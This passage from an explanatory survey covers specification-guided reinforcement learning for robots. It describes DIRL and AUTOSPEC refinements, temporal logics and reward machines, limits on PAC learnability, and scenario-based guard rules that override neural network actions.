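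The second experiment used a simulated Fetch robot arm, whose state consists of 25 numbers. To pick up a block and place it, the arm had to move its gripper near the block, hold it, lift it and bring it to a goal position. DIRL learned this task, as well as a version with a fixed goal and a third task with a choice between two sequences of goals. The other methods were ineffective. According to the 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, DIRL needed fewer than 400,000 samples for pick-and-place. None of the three tasks included an "ensuring" clause, so the experiment tested sequencing on a more complex robot but not safety.

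### Where DIRL falls short

DIRL assumes that it can restart the robot in any state it has observed. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to repeat the earlier legs of the task to return to that state. If it completes those legs 72 per cent of the time, it needs about 1.4 attempts on average for each new start.

DIRL also commits to one path through the graph. A wall might divide a region in two, so that one onward route works only from the left half and another only from the right. If the robot arrives in each half equally often, any fixed path succeeds at most half the time, whereas a policy that chose the route after the robot arrived could always succeed.

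Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when edge weights are fixed, but in DIRL the weight of an edge depends on how the robot reached it. For example, one route to q might succeed 95 per cent of the time but use so much fuel that the next leg succeeds only 50 per cent of the time. Another might succeed 90 per cent of the time and leave enough fuel for 90 per cent on the next leg. DIRL would keep the first route because it is more likely to reach q, and its overall success rate would be 47.5 per cent instead of 81. According to the tutorial, the method therefore no longer guarantees an optimal policy.

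### Repairing a specification that is too coarse

A similar problem arises within a region. A policy completes its leg by reaching any state in its target region, even one from which the robot can't continue. In an example from Ambadkar and colleagues, the middle region of a task contains a trap. A robot that enters the trap has completed the first leg but can never complete the second.

Their program, AUTOSPEC, changes the specification to avoid such problems. It works together with a learner such as DIRL, and the user sets a threshold p for the success rate of each edge. If a trained policy falls below p, AUTOSPEC collects sample runs and tries four changes, starting with the one that alters the graph least:

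1. SeqRefine shrinks the target region and the safe region.
2. AddRefine splits the leg in two by adding a waypoint, a new region built from the midpoints of successful runs.
3. PastRefine shrinks the region where the leg starts. It looks for a flat boundary between the starting states of successful and failed runs, and keeps the successful side.
4. OrRefine adds a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target.

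PastRefine can remove the trap by requiring the previous leg to end in the part of the middle region from which the robot can continue.

SeqRefine relies on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins. SeqRefine uses two rules:

- The new target region is the part of the old one that lies inside the convex hull of the target states that the sample runs reached.
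- The new safe region is the old one minus the convex hull of the last k states of every run that ended in a violation.

The second rule includes states that precede a violation, so the robot learns to avoid places that tend to lead to one. But the robot must first break the original rule several times, so this approach is better suited to a simulator than to a physical robot.

Convex hulls are a crude tool. If runs hit the posts on both sides of a doorway, the convex hull of those failures covers the gap, and the new specification forbids the robot from using the doorway. If there is no other doorway, retraining will fail and AUTOSPEC will reject the change. If there is another, the change may succeed, but it rules out every route through the first. The target region can have the opposite problem, where the hull includes a trap because the robot reached points on every side of it.

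### What a sound refinement preserves

Ambadkar and colleagues call a new specification a refinement of the old one if every trajectory that satisfies the new one also satisfies the old one. They prove that all four changes have this property, which they call soundness. A robot that reaches the smaller target region has also reached the larger one, and a robot that stays in the smaller safe region has stayed in the larger one. The waypoint and the detour keep the original edge's safety condition, so each is one way of completing that edge.

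Any policy therefore satisfies the original specification at least as often as the refined one. If a policy satisfies the refined specification in 60 per cent of test runs, it satisfies the original in at least 60 per cent of them.

The theorem guarantees only that a refinement respects what the user wrote, which may differ from what the user meant. Ambadkar (2026) makes a broader claim in a thesis summary also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, writing that the refined specification "remains true to the user's original intent". If the user forgets to specify a no-fly zone, a run through that zone still counts as a success, and AddRefine may place a waypoint inside it. If the original specification is stricter than the user intended, a sound refinement cannot relax it.

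Soundness also doesn't ensure that any good solutions remain. A specification that no trajectory can satisfy is a sound refinement of every specification. AUTOSPEC guards against this by retraining and measuring the success rate, but its refinements may still exclude the shortest or most fuel-efficient route.

AUTOSPEC may also miss a useful refinement. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no sound method can avoid this in every case, because when states are continuous, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy reaches a region with a given probability.

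### How much the refinements helped

Ambadkar and colleagues designed a separate nine-room test for each kind of failure, and report these success rates:

| Change | Problem in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target region | part of the goal region is blocked | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine, safe region | the shortest path uses a narrow passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | the leg crosses many rooms | 20% | 90% |
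| PastRefine | the goal is out of reach from some starting states | 40% | 80% |

In a fifth test, OrRefine found a detour where the direct route had a success rate of zero. These tests show that each change can fix the problem it was designed for. However, the published algorithm keeps a change only if it raises the edge's success rate above p. The experiments set p to 0.99, and none of the rates in the table reaches that, so they seem to have used a more lenient rule.

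Improving one edge may also make another harder. When PastRefine shrinks a region in the middle of a task, the edge leading into that region has a smaller target. If the success rate on the second edge rises from 40 to 80 per cent but the rate on the first falls from 95 to 60, the success rate for the whole task rises only from 38 to 48 per cent.

A larger test used 100 rooms and a task with two choices between intermediate regions. With DIRL as the learner, AUTOSPEC raised the success rate for the whole task from almost 0 to about 60 per cent. AUTOSPEC could not help LSTS, a learner that spreads its training over many edges at once, because three of the regions had a success rate of zero and AUTOSPEC had no successful runs from which to compute a refinement. AUTOSPEC therefore works best on tasks that the learner can already do occasionally.

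Ambadkar and colleagues then randomised the doors and the positions of the regions, using a different building for each of five training runs. The success rate of DIRL alone stayed at about 20 per cent. With AUTOSPEC, it was about 60 per cent according to the main text and about 50 according to the appendix. In four of the five buildings, the main obstacle was getting out of a central region, where refinement raised the success rate from 10–15 per cent to 50–70. Training took an average of 390 seconds with AUTOSPEC and about 240 without it.

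Each whole-task success rate is the product of the edge success rates along the best path, not a measurement from complete runs. It is accurate only if each edge was tested from the states in which the robot reaches it.

AUTOSPEC also refined the specification for a simulated robot arm that had to reach two regions in turn and could not sense a wall in its way. AUTOSPEC shrank the first region to the part that the arm could reach, and then to the part from which the arm could reach the second region.

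### Later methods

DIRL and AUTOSPEC learn one task at a time. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* extends the approach to families of similar tasks, such as moving a tower of blocks one by one, where only the heights change. Its method, DIBS, trains policies for some of the tasks and then fits polynomials that predict each weight in the next task's network from the same weight in the previous one.

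DIBS applies this formula to individual legs rather than whole tasks, because one formula for a whole task could not easily capture sudden changes in the best route. For example, as the goal moves gradually to the right, the best route may switch from one intermediate region to another. Training also penalises large differences between the weights of neighbouring policies. Without this penalty, the best run on a simulated drone solved 3 new tasks instead of 26.

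Across all tests, DIBS solved 6.19 times as large a share of new tasks as GenRL, the earlier method it builds on. A task counted as solved if the policy satisfied the specification in more than 90 per cent of 1,000 runs, so a task could count as solved even if the policy broke a safety condition in almost a tenth of its runs.

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses the structure of the specification to train a single policy in stages. It writes the task as a tree whose leaves are simple requirements, such as reaching a target, and whose branches combine them in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. The policy first practises the leaves, then larger parts of the tree and finally the whole task. If progress stalls, the program divides sample runs into the parts that belong to each leaf, finds the leaf with the lowest score and returns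 to practising it. It never returns to a safety requirement in this way, even if that requirement has the lowest score. Unlike AUTOSPEC, the method leaves the specification unchanged.

The staged training helped most when the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In a simulation with continuous movement, the robot satisfied the specification in 64 per cent of runs with staged training, but in none with a similar reward without the stages. On a grid, it did so in 85 per cent of runs with the stages and 74 per cent without them. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also report that SPECTRL never completed a sequence of two targets, but their version of SPECTRL used a sparse reward without the partial credit described earlier. That version scored almost the same as a plain reward for finishing the task, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the original SPECTRL works. They did not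 test DIRL.

A learner may not need to be given the structure at all. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) does not give its learner an automaton, but reports better results on linear temporal logic specifications than methods that use one. Its learner also handled a requirement that no finite automaton can express, in which some number of events of one kind must be followed by the same number of another kind.

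## What can other formal languages state, and what do they cost?

Many robot jobs have no last step. On a patrol, for example, the quadcopter must keep visiting q and p for as long as it runs, stay out of O, and return to its charger within 20 seconds whenever a low-battery signal comes on.

SPECTRL can directly state only the part about O. A designer can specify ten rounds by writing "reach q; reach p" ten times, but cannot specify endless rounds. The language also has no conditionals or clock, and "ensuring" tests one state at a time, so it cannot directly express the charger rule, which links two moments. A designer could add a timer to the robot's state that starts at the signal and resets at the charger, then write "ensuring timer ≤ 20". But that means building by hand the kind of memory that the compiler normally supplies.

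### One patrol in three notations

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", plus "next", which refers to the following time step. In LTL the patrol reads:

always eventually (at q) and always eventually (at p) and always (outside O) and always (battery low implies at charger within 200 steps)

"Always eventually at q" means that at every moment another visit to q still lies ahead, so the robot visits q infinitely often. "Within 200 steps" is short for "at charger, or next (at charger, or next (...))", with 200 nested uses of "next". LTL counts steps, not seconds, so a robot that chooses ten actions a second needs this whole formula to express a 20-second deadline. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) give a similar example in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, where "a holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms.

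Signal temporal logic (STL) uses inequalities over measured quantities as its predicates, and its operators can carry time limits:

always eventually (distance to q < 1) and always eventually (distance to p < 1) and always (distance to O > 0.3) and always (battery < 20% implies eventually, within 20 seconds, distance to charger < 1)

A reward machine is an automaton with a reward on each transition. The designer can draw it directly:

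| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| heading for q | at q | heading for p | 1 |
| heading for p | at p | heading for q | 1 |
| either | in O | failed | 0 |
| either | 20 seconds since the low-battery signal, with no visit to the charger | failed | 0 |

The two "heading" states form a loop, so the patrol never ends. The last event needs a timer. The designer can either add 200 counting states or define the event with an STL formula, as Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) do in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*.

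### From an LTL formula to a reward

To turn an LTL formula into a learning signal, a program translates it into an automaton, then pairs the automaton's state with the robot's state. These pairs are the states of a new MDP, called the product, in which an ordinary learning algorithm can work. For endless tasks the automaton is usually a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. In the patrol, the automaton can enter an accepting state each time the robot completes a round.

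The translation is easy to get wrong. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), the first method of this kind, from 2014, used a different type of automaton, and researchers found counterexamples to it five years later.

The product supplies the memory that a reward on the robot's own state lacks. Abel and colleagues proved that such rewards cannot express some tasks, and they give an efficient test of whether a suitable reward exists in a finite environment. Their linear program takes the set of acceptable policies and either returns a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The test requires a model of the environment, and its result may not hold in a different environment. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both.

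Even with memory, the learner still faces the difficulty of adding up rewards over an endless run. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes one way to do this. At an accepting state, the robot receives a small reward r, and all later rewards are multiplied by 1 − r. Elsewhere it receives nothing, and later rewards are multiplied by 1 − r², which shrinks them less. A run that is always in an accepting state has a return of 1.

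In a hypothetical comparison under this scheme, a slow patrol never fails and reaches an accepting state every 100 steps. A fast patrol reaches one every 10 steps, but in 30 per cent of runs it enters O before earning any reward.

| | Runs that satisfy the formula | Return if r = 0.01 | Return if r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow patrol | 100% | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Fast patrol | 70% | 0.64 | 0.69 |

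With r = 0.01, the learner prefers the patrol that enters O in three runs out of ten. With r = 0.001, it makes the right choice. Yang and colleagues note that for some schemes a small enough setting always exists, but how small it must be depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

The problem extends beyond this scheme. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no reward machine with discounted rewards gives the right optimal policy for every set of transition probabilities, even for a task as simple as reaching a region or avoiding one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the reward for reaching a target is 1. A policy that always reaches the target, but takes 500 steps, is worth less than 0.007, while a policy that reaches it at once in 1 per cent of runs, and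 otherwise never, is worth about 0.01. A discount factor closer to 1 fixes this example, but the same problem occurs again in a slower environment.

Using the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum solves the problem for reaching and avoiding, since a delay of 500 steps does not change the average over an endless run. This does not work for the patrol. A robot that visits q once an hour satisfies "always eventually at q" just as fully as one that hovers there, but if being at q earns more reward than being away, frequent visits give a higher average than rare ones. The learner may then choose a policy that usually hovers at q but sometimes fails altogether over one that is certain to keep returning. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the labels can avoid this in every environment. They leave open whether a machine designed for one robot's particular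 states and actions could.

### Why no fixed amount of training is enough

Even with the right objective, a learning algorithm needs a criterion for how much training is enough. The usual one is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). After some number of samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. That number may depend on δ, ε and the size of the environment, but not on its unknown transition probabilities.

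Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. Their argument starts from a pair of small environments, which one can picture as a room with two buttons. Each press of one button has a probability p of opening the door to the goal. Each press of the other has the same probability of opening a trapdoor. Otherwise nothing happens. Until the robot has seen something open, it can only guess which button is which, so to choose correctly with probability 1 − δ it needs at least

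log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For 90 per cent confidence that is 161 presses if p is 0.01, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot does not know p, no number chosen in advance is sure to be enough.

The requirement "never fall through the trapdoor" has the same difficulty, so the result covers prohibitions as well as goals. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for unbounded safety requirements. Every clause of the patrol specification is unbounded, including the charger rule, which has a deadline but applies forever.

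Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to learn a good policy in 90 per cent of attempts rose steeply as p fell. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a learner may still find an excellent patrol, but nobody can tell from the amount of training alone whether it has.

### Ways round the limit

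One response is to limit the task to a fixed number of steps. If the robot in the room has only 500 steps, a trapdoor that opens once in a million presses hardly matters, because even a robot that always presses the wrong button falls in less than 0.05 per cent of runs. Yang and colleagues name SPECTRL as a language that takes this approach. However, any guarantee for a 500-step patrol covers only those 500 steps.

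Discounting has a similar effect because it gives distant events little weight, and algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the relaxed versions of LTL are also learnable when r is fixed. But such a guarantee would apply only to the relaxed objective, under which the fast patrol scored higher than the safe one at r = 0.01.

A designer can also assume that the environment's transition probabilities have a known minimum. If p is known to be at least 0.01, 161 presses are enough in the two-button room, and Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm whose guarantee relies on such a minimum. This assumption is reasonable for a simulator whose programmer set the probabilities. For a drone outdoors, the designer would need a lower limit on the probability of the rarest gust that matters, which is hard to obtain from data because such gusts are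 rare.

The least demanding option is an algorithm that returns a policy and whatever error bound it could establish. That bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Choosing the numbers in a reward machine

The designer of a reward machine also chooses its rewards, so some of the problems of hand-written rewards return. In an example from Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, which uses the pole-balancing task cart-pole, the cart had to visit region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there. The machine gave 1 reward per step at first, 2 per step after a visit to A and 10 per step in B. Some learned policies reached A and stayed on the left, where they collected 2 per step without the risk of crossing to B.

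Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then added a second machine, which ended the run if the cart got stuck. An STL formula defined stuck as staying on the left half of the track for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. Without the second machine, some of the ten training runs levelled off at a total reward of about 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000. The formula is short and easy to read, but the designer has to know how the learner gets stuck before writing it.

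In a second test, a simulated agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12-by-12 grid, the average score over five training runs was 0.98 with a reward machine and 0.20 with standard PPO. A failed run scored 0 and a quick success nearly 1, so each failure lowered a five-run average by about 0.2, and 0.20 is about what one success and four failures would give. The gap did not widen steadily with grid size. Both methods scored 0.97 on a 7-by-7 grid, but on the smallest grid, 6 by 6, the average was 0.95 with a reward machine and 0.18 with standard PPO.

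### Margins and what a minimum hides

STL gives each run a margin, calculated with the same kind of minimum and maximum rules as SPECTRL's scores. For the constraint "always more than 0.3 m from O", a run with distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35 m at three steps has margins of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 m at those steps. "Always" takes the smallest, so the run's margin is 0.05 m.

If the robot kept 2 m away at the first step, the margin would still be 0.05, so the learner would not detect the improvement. No later step can raise the margin after a violation, so once the robot has been 0.1 m from O, the margin stays at −0.2 or below.

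Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, who use behaviour trees with STL formulas as leaves, reward the change in margin from one step to the next. After a violation that change can be zero for the rest of the run, so they add a penalty for every step on which the robot is breaking a safety rule. In their continuous reach-and-avoid task, the full method satisfied the specification in 64 per cent of runs. Without the penalty the figure was zero, and with the penalty but without the staged training it was 37 per cent. Success was 20 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 72 per cent with a weight of 1, so the designer again has a weight to tune. Results also varied widely among the 20 trained policies: 8 satisfied the specification in at least 90 per cent of runs and two never did.

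The trees make some tasks much shorter to write. "At least three of these five targets" takes a single node, while an LTL formula has to list the combinations. A repeat node specifies a fixed number of rounds, which gives a finite version of the patrol. On a small grid with three rounds of two targets, the tree method succeeded in 99 per cent of runs and a plain STL margin in 100 per cent. A reward derived from a Büchi automaton succeeded in only 40 per cent, down from 95 per cent on a single round. On this task the graded reward seems to have mattered more than the tree. The heaviest computation is the search for the best way to divide each run into rounds, which becomes slow for long runs.

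### Remembering a deadline

The charger rule adds another complication, because the reward at any moment depends on when the low-battery signal came on. The simplest remedy is to give the policy its past observations. A 20-second deadline at ten steps a second requires 200 past observations, and a formula without time limits may require the whole history.

Bozkurt and colleagues instead store timers, by translating the STL formula into an automaton that can split into copies. When the low-battery signal comes on, one copy continues to check for later signals while another starts a clock and checks whether the robot has reached the charger. The run succeeds only if every copy ends in an accepting state. The policy receives a list of the copies and their clocks, and the reward depends on how many copies are in accepting states. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest possible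 return, 1, satisfies the formula with probability 1.

They tested the method on a task much like the patrol, using cart-pole, three simulated robot arms and a simulated robot hand. A position signal had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. In the harder version, it also had to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to either target region. The baselines learned from STL margins, with either a window of up to 500 past readings or a recurrent network, which learns which past information to keep.

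Without the deadline, the timer method quickly reached a 100 per cent success rate, and the baselines were competitive on only one of the arms. With the deadline, the baselines did much worse, while the timer method still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. The timer method and the baselines differed in both rewards and memory, so the experiment does not show how much the timers alone contributed. A version that used only true-or-false predicates succeeded about as often as the full method, but usually with smaller margins.

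The list of timers held at most 50 entries, and the method treats any timer that does not fit as a failure. Fifty entries were enough for a 30-step deadline, but in the quadcopter's patrol, a low-battery signal that stayed on could start a new 200-step timer at every step and soon fill the list. A signal that comes on for a single step would avoid this.

### Putting the measurements into the formula

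With LTL formulas and ordinary reward machines, the code of a labelling function determines when "at q" is true, so an error in that code changes the task without changing the formula. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) moves these tests into the specification by allowing predicates that contain arithmetic and data. A warehouse robot's first subtask might require that the squared distance to the shelf is below r², the item's ID is H123 and its weight is below 10. At each step, an SMT solver, a general-purpose program for deciding such statements, checks which predicates are true. The rest of the method uses the familiar automaton, product MDP and reward for completing the task.

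The full language is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is satisfiable. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the operators that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step. To express a rule such as "speed never rises by more than 1 per step", the state must then include the previous speed. The restricted language is decidable if the chosen arithmetic or data theory is decidable.

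The reward is also sparse, so the method generates artificial experience. It replays each step as if the automaton had been in each of its other states, and it treats the state in which a run ended as if that had been the goal. Olivieri and colleagues tested this on simulated parking tasks, with 20 training runs for each method. On the hardest task, only training with both techniques produced a successful policy. These experiments don't test whether designers make fewer mistakes when they write the measurements into the formula.

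## How do scenario-based guard rules override a neural network?

The languages described so far act mainly through the reward. A guard rule instead leaves the network unchanged and replaces its chosen action when certain conditions hold. Suppose a quadcopter's network gives "forward" a score of 0.7, "left" 0.2 and "hover" 0.1. If a rule blocks "forward" near the no-fly region O, the quadcopter goes left.

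A single rule of this kind is just an if-statement. With dozens of rules, some of which depend on earlier events, the designer needs a way to write each one separately and still work out what they do together. Scenario-based programming, also called behavioural programming, provides this. David Harel and colleagues developed it for ordinary software, and *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) lists a nano-satellite and an autonomous rover among its uses.

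### Request, wait for, block

A program consists of scenarios, each of which describes one thing that the system should do or must avoid. Every scenario runs until it reaches a synchronisation point, where it pauses and declares three sets of events:

- events that it requests
- events that it waits for but does not request
- events that it blocks

Once all the scenarios have paused, the program picks one event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. If several events qualify, it can choose at random or by priority. The scenarios that requested or waited for the chosen event then continue to their next synchronisation point, while the others stay paused.

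The standard example is a system that mixes hot and cold water. One scenario requests a dose of hot water three times, and another does the same for cold water. In *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) add a third scenario to prevent two hot doses in a row. It waits for a hot dose, then blocks hot water until some other event happens. The programmer can add this scenario without editing the first two.

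The third scenario reduces the number of possible orders for the six doses from 20 to four. *From Stories to Bugs* (Weiss, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2026), which uses scenarios to test software, gives a similar count for three presses of a green button and ten of a red one. Blocking two green presses in a row reduces the number of orders from 286 to 165, because the ten red presses leave 11 gaps and each gap can hold at most one green press.

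These counts include only complete runs. If the water system pours all three cold doses first and then a hot one, only requests for hot water remain. The third scenario is still blocking hot water, so the program stops with two doses left to pour. Four of its eight possible runs end early this way. A stricter scenario that makes hot and cold doses alternate would avoid the problem.

### How two scenarios combine

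*On-the-Fly Construction of Composite Events in Scenario-Based Modeling Using Constraint Solvers* (Katz, Marron and colleagues, 2019) defines a scenario as an automaton (Q, δ, q₀, R, B). Q is the set of synchronisation points, and the scenario starts at q₀. At point q, it requests the events in R(q) and blocks those in B(q). After event e, it can move from q to any point in δ(q, e).

Two scenarios combine into a single larger one:

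- Its states are pairs (q₁, q₂), one point from each scenario.
- It requests R₁(q₁) ∪ R₂(q₂), every event that either scenario requests.
- It blocks B₁(q₁) ∪ B₂(q₂), every event that either scenario blocks.
- After an event, each half of the pair moves according to its own δ.

The program can trigger any event that is in R but not in B. For example, just after the first hot dose, R is {hot, cold} and B is {hot}, so the next dose has to be cold.

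The result is itself a scenario, so any number of scenarios can combine in the same way. Because one block overrides any number of requests, designers can add scenarios without weakening existing prohibitions. But a new scenario may block the last available event and so prevent something that should happen.

Blocking also works only on events that the program controls, so a scenario that blocks the command "forward" can't stop a gust of wind from pushing the quadcopter into O.

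### The network as one more scenario

*Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) defines a guard rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩. P is a condition on the network's inputs, Q is a condition on its outputs, and α is the action to take instead when both hold. For the quadcopter, P might be "O is less than 2 metres away", Q might be "forward has the highest score", and α might be "hover".

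Katz treats the network as a scenario too. This scenario waits for an input, such as a set of sensor readings, and requests the action that the network scores highest. Each guard rule is another scenario, which can block that action. If one does, the program takes the highest-scoring action that no scenario blocks.

A scenario moves from one synchronisation point to another, so a rule can depend on past events. For example, a rule against turning left more than five times in a row only has to count left turns.

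The next-highest action may be unsafe too. The quadcopter may turn left to avoid O and hit a tree unless another rule blocks "left". A designer who wants the quadcopter to hover has to block every other action. The override may also take the robot into states it rarely met in training, which is one reason to train with the scenarios included.

Override rules also cannot depend on the action that the network is choosing at that moment, because scenarios declare what they block before the program selects an event. Suppose the network has three outputs, y1, y2 and y3, and the rule is "if the network chooses y1, take y2 instead". Blocking only y1 might lead to y3. Blocking both y1 and y3 ensures y2, but it also overrides the network when its first choice was y3, which the rule was supposed to allow. To address this, Ashrov and Katz (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override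 Rules*, add a "modifier" scenario that receives the network's choice and can change it before it takes effect.

### Two rules that leave no action

In one of Katz's examples, a network has two inputs and two outputs, y1 and y2. The first rule changes y1 to y2 for certain inputs, including (2, 1), by blocking y1. The second rule prevents the program from choosing y2 three times in a row. If the input is (2, 1) three times running, the program gets stuck:

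| Step | First rule blocks | Second rule blocks | Chosen output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y1 | nothing | y2 |
| 2 | y1 | nothing | y2 |
| 3 | y1 | y2 | none |

This is a deadlock. Either rule alone would be harmless, but together they block both outputs at the third step, whatever their scores, so retraining the network wouldn't help. On a physical robot, the effect depends on what the motors do without a new command. A wheeled robot might stop, but a quadcopter that keeps its last velocity could fly into O.

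Designers can look for such conflicts with model checking, in which a program explores every combination of states that the scenarios can reach. If it finds a deadlock, it reports the sequence of events that leads there, in this case (2, 1) three times. The model checker can assume that the network may rank the actions in any order, so it doesn't need to analyse the network's weights. This assumption covers everything the network could do, but the checker may then report conflicts that this network would never cause.

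A model checker can find the conflict, but the designer has to decide which rule takes priority. One solution is to suspend the second rule whenever the first applies. Another is to keep one action, such as "land", that no rule may block.

### Rules that make something happen

Guard rules mostly prevent actions, but Katz also uses them to enforce some liveness properties. If the network keeps choosing the same action, a scenario can block that action after n repeats. A quadcopter that keeps hovering, for example, would have to do something else after 50 steps. As with a deadline, the limit turns a liveness property into a safety property, which blocking can enforce. But the rule only ensures that the quadcopter moves now and then. It could hover for 50 steps, drift left for one and hover again, without ever reaching its target.

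Yaacov and colleagues argue that the standard request-and-block protocol can't enforce liveness properties in general. They give the example of a railway crossing that at least three freight trains must approach:

- One scenario requests three freight trains.
- Another requests three maintenance trains.
- A third keeps requesting passenger trains forever.
- A fourth blocks the next freight train until a maintenance train has come.

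If all three maintenance trains come first and one freight train follows, the fourth scenario blocks the other two freight trains forever. Passenger trains keep arriving, so the system does not deadlock, and a model checker would have to check the liveness requirement to find the problem.

They solve this by letting a scenario mark some of its states as "must-finish", meaning it still has something to achieve. A run is live if no scenario stays in such states forever. The freight scenario is in a must-finish state until its third train arrives, so the run above isn't live.

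To choose events that lead to a live run, the program has to plan ahead. Yaacov and colleagues offer two ways to do this. In the first, they translate the scenarios into a Büchi automaton, and a synthesis algorithm uses it to work out suitable choices. In the second, they translate the scenarios into an MDP with a reward for live behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns what to choose. They prove the MDP method correct, but a neural network may only approximate its solution. In that case, the blocks still hold on every run, but the reward only encourages the program to meet the must-finish requirements.

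### From a list of actions to continuous values

So far, every action has come from a short list, but a drone's velocity can take infinitely many values, and the drone may need to turn and climb at the same time. Katz and colleagues therefore let each scenario contribute a formula over numeric variables instead of a set of events. A constraint solver, such as an SMT solver, then looks for values that satisfy the combined formula.

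In their drone example, h is the horizontal turning rate, with positive values to the right, and v is the vertical rate. Four scenarios contribute one constraint each:

| Purpose | Constraint |
|---|---|
| vertical limits of the drone | −5 ≤ v ≤ 5 |
| horizontal limits of the drone | −10 ≤ h ≤ 10 |
| turn right towards the destination | h ≥ 6 |
| avoid a wire ahead | h ≤ −3 or v ≥ 2 |

The solver can return h = 8 and v = 3, so the drone turns right and climbs over the wire. No single scenario specifies this manoeuvre, because the navigation scenario doesn't mention wires and the wire scenario doesn't mention the destination.

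Suppose a fifth scenario keeps the drone below a ceiling by requiring v ≤ 1. The drone then has to turn left to avoid the wire, but the navigation scenario requires a right turn. No values satisfy all five constraints, so the program stops, and the navigation goal has in effect prevented the drone from avoiding the wire.

Labelling constraints as hard or soft can prevent this. Katz and colleagues do so in another example, which installs software packages, and the solver satisfies all the hard constraints and as many soft ones as it can. If navigation were a soft constraint, the drone would turn left and avoid the wire, though it would miss its turning for the destination.

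The way the solver combines requests can have unintended effects. Traditional scenario programs trigger an event if at least one scenario requests it, so the solver joins requests with "or". If one scenario requests x₁ > 50 and another requests x₂ > 50, then x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 51 is a valid answer, although neither scenario requested x₁ = 0. If x₁ and x₂ were the power settings for a robot's two wheels, the robot would turn instead of driving forward. Katz and colleagues suggest solving for each set of variables separately, or choosing the answer that satisfies the most requests.

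Continuous values also make it harder to fall back on the network's second-ranked action, because the network does not output a list of scored actions. The designer will usually want the permitted velocity closest to the network's output, and the framework allows this as an optimisation goal. Without such a goal, the solver may return any permitted velocity, and a rule meant to make a small correction could change the robot's course completely.

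Katz and colleagues also wrote a controller for a simulated rover that follows another rover at a safe distance. When the following rover's heading was off by more than 3 degrees, one scenario required more power on one side than the other, and a separate scenario determined how much. The rover behaved much as it had under an earlier scenario program without a solver, so the main benefit was that each scenario could stay closer to a single requirement.

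### How well the tools scale

BPpy is a Python library for scenario-based programs. In a 2025 study, Yaacov and colleagues tested it with solvers, model checkers and reinforcement learning. In a game about filling and emptying water buckets, the solver's running time stayed constant as the buckets got larger, while the running time of a version that listed every possible event grew exponentially. But when the task was to find a point between a polygon and the circle around it, trying points on a grid took about the same time as the solver or less until the polygon had 164 sides.

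The BPpy study also compared two ways to verify a program. An explicit model checker, BPjs, examines the states one by one. BPpy's symbolic model checker analyses each scenario separately and then represents many combined states at once with binary decision diagrams, a compact encoding of logical formulas. The water programs in this test had 90 portions and two or three cold-water scenarios:

| Program | Kinds of event | Combined states | Symbolic | Explicit |
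|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, two cold scenarios | 3 | 8,462 | 5.3 s | 215.6 s |
| Water, three cold scenarios | 4 | 519,151 | 7.4 s | over 1 hour |
| Six dining philosophers | 36 | 30,862 | over 1 hour | 56.8 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21 | 69,502 | over 1 hour | 1,852.1 s |

The dining philosophers problem is a standard puzzle about processes that compete for shared resources. The symbolic method worked well with many states but poorly with many kinds of event. It would therefore suit a robot with a few actions and long counters in its rules better than one with dozens of actions.

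A third method checks only runs up to a fixed length. It took 26.1 seconds on tic-tac-toe, compared with 750.6 seconds for BPjs under a similar limit. For a guard-rule program, such a check would miss any deadlock that appears only in longer runs.

BPpy can also calculate probabilities if the programmer specifies how likely each random event is. This works best for small programs. For a version of the Monty Hall game-show puzzle with ten doors and one prize, building the model took 0.6 seconds when the host opened one door but more than two hours when the host opened six.

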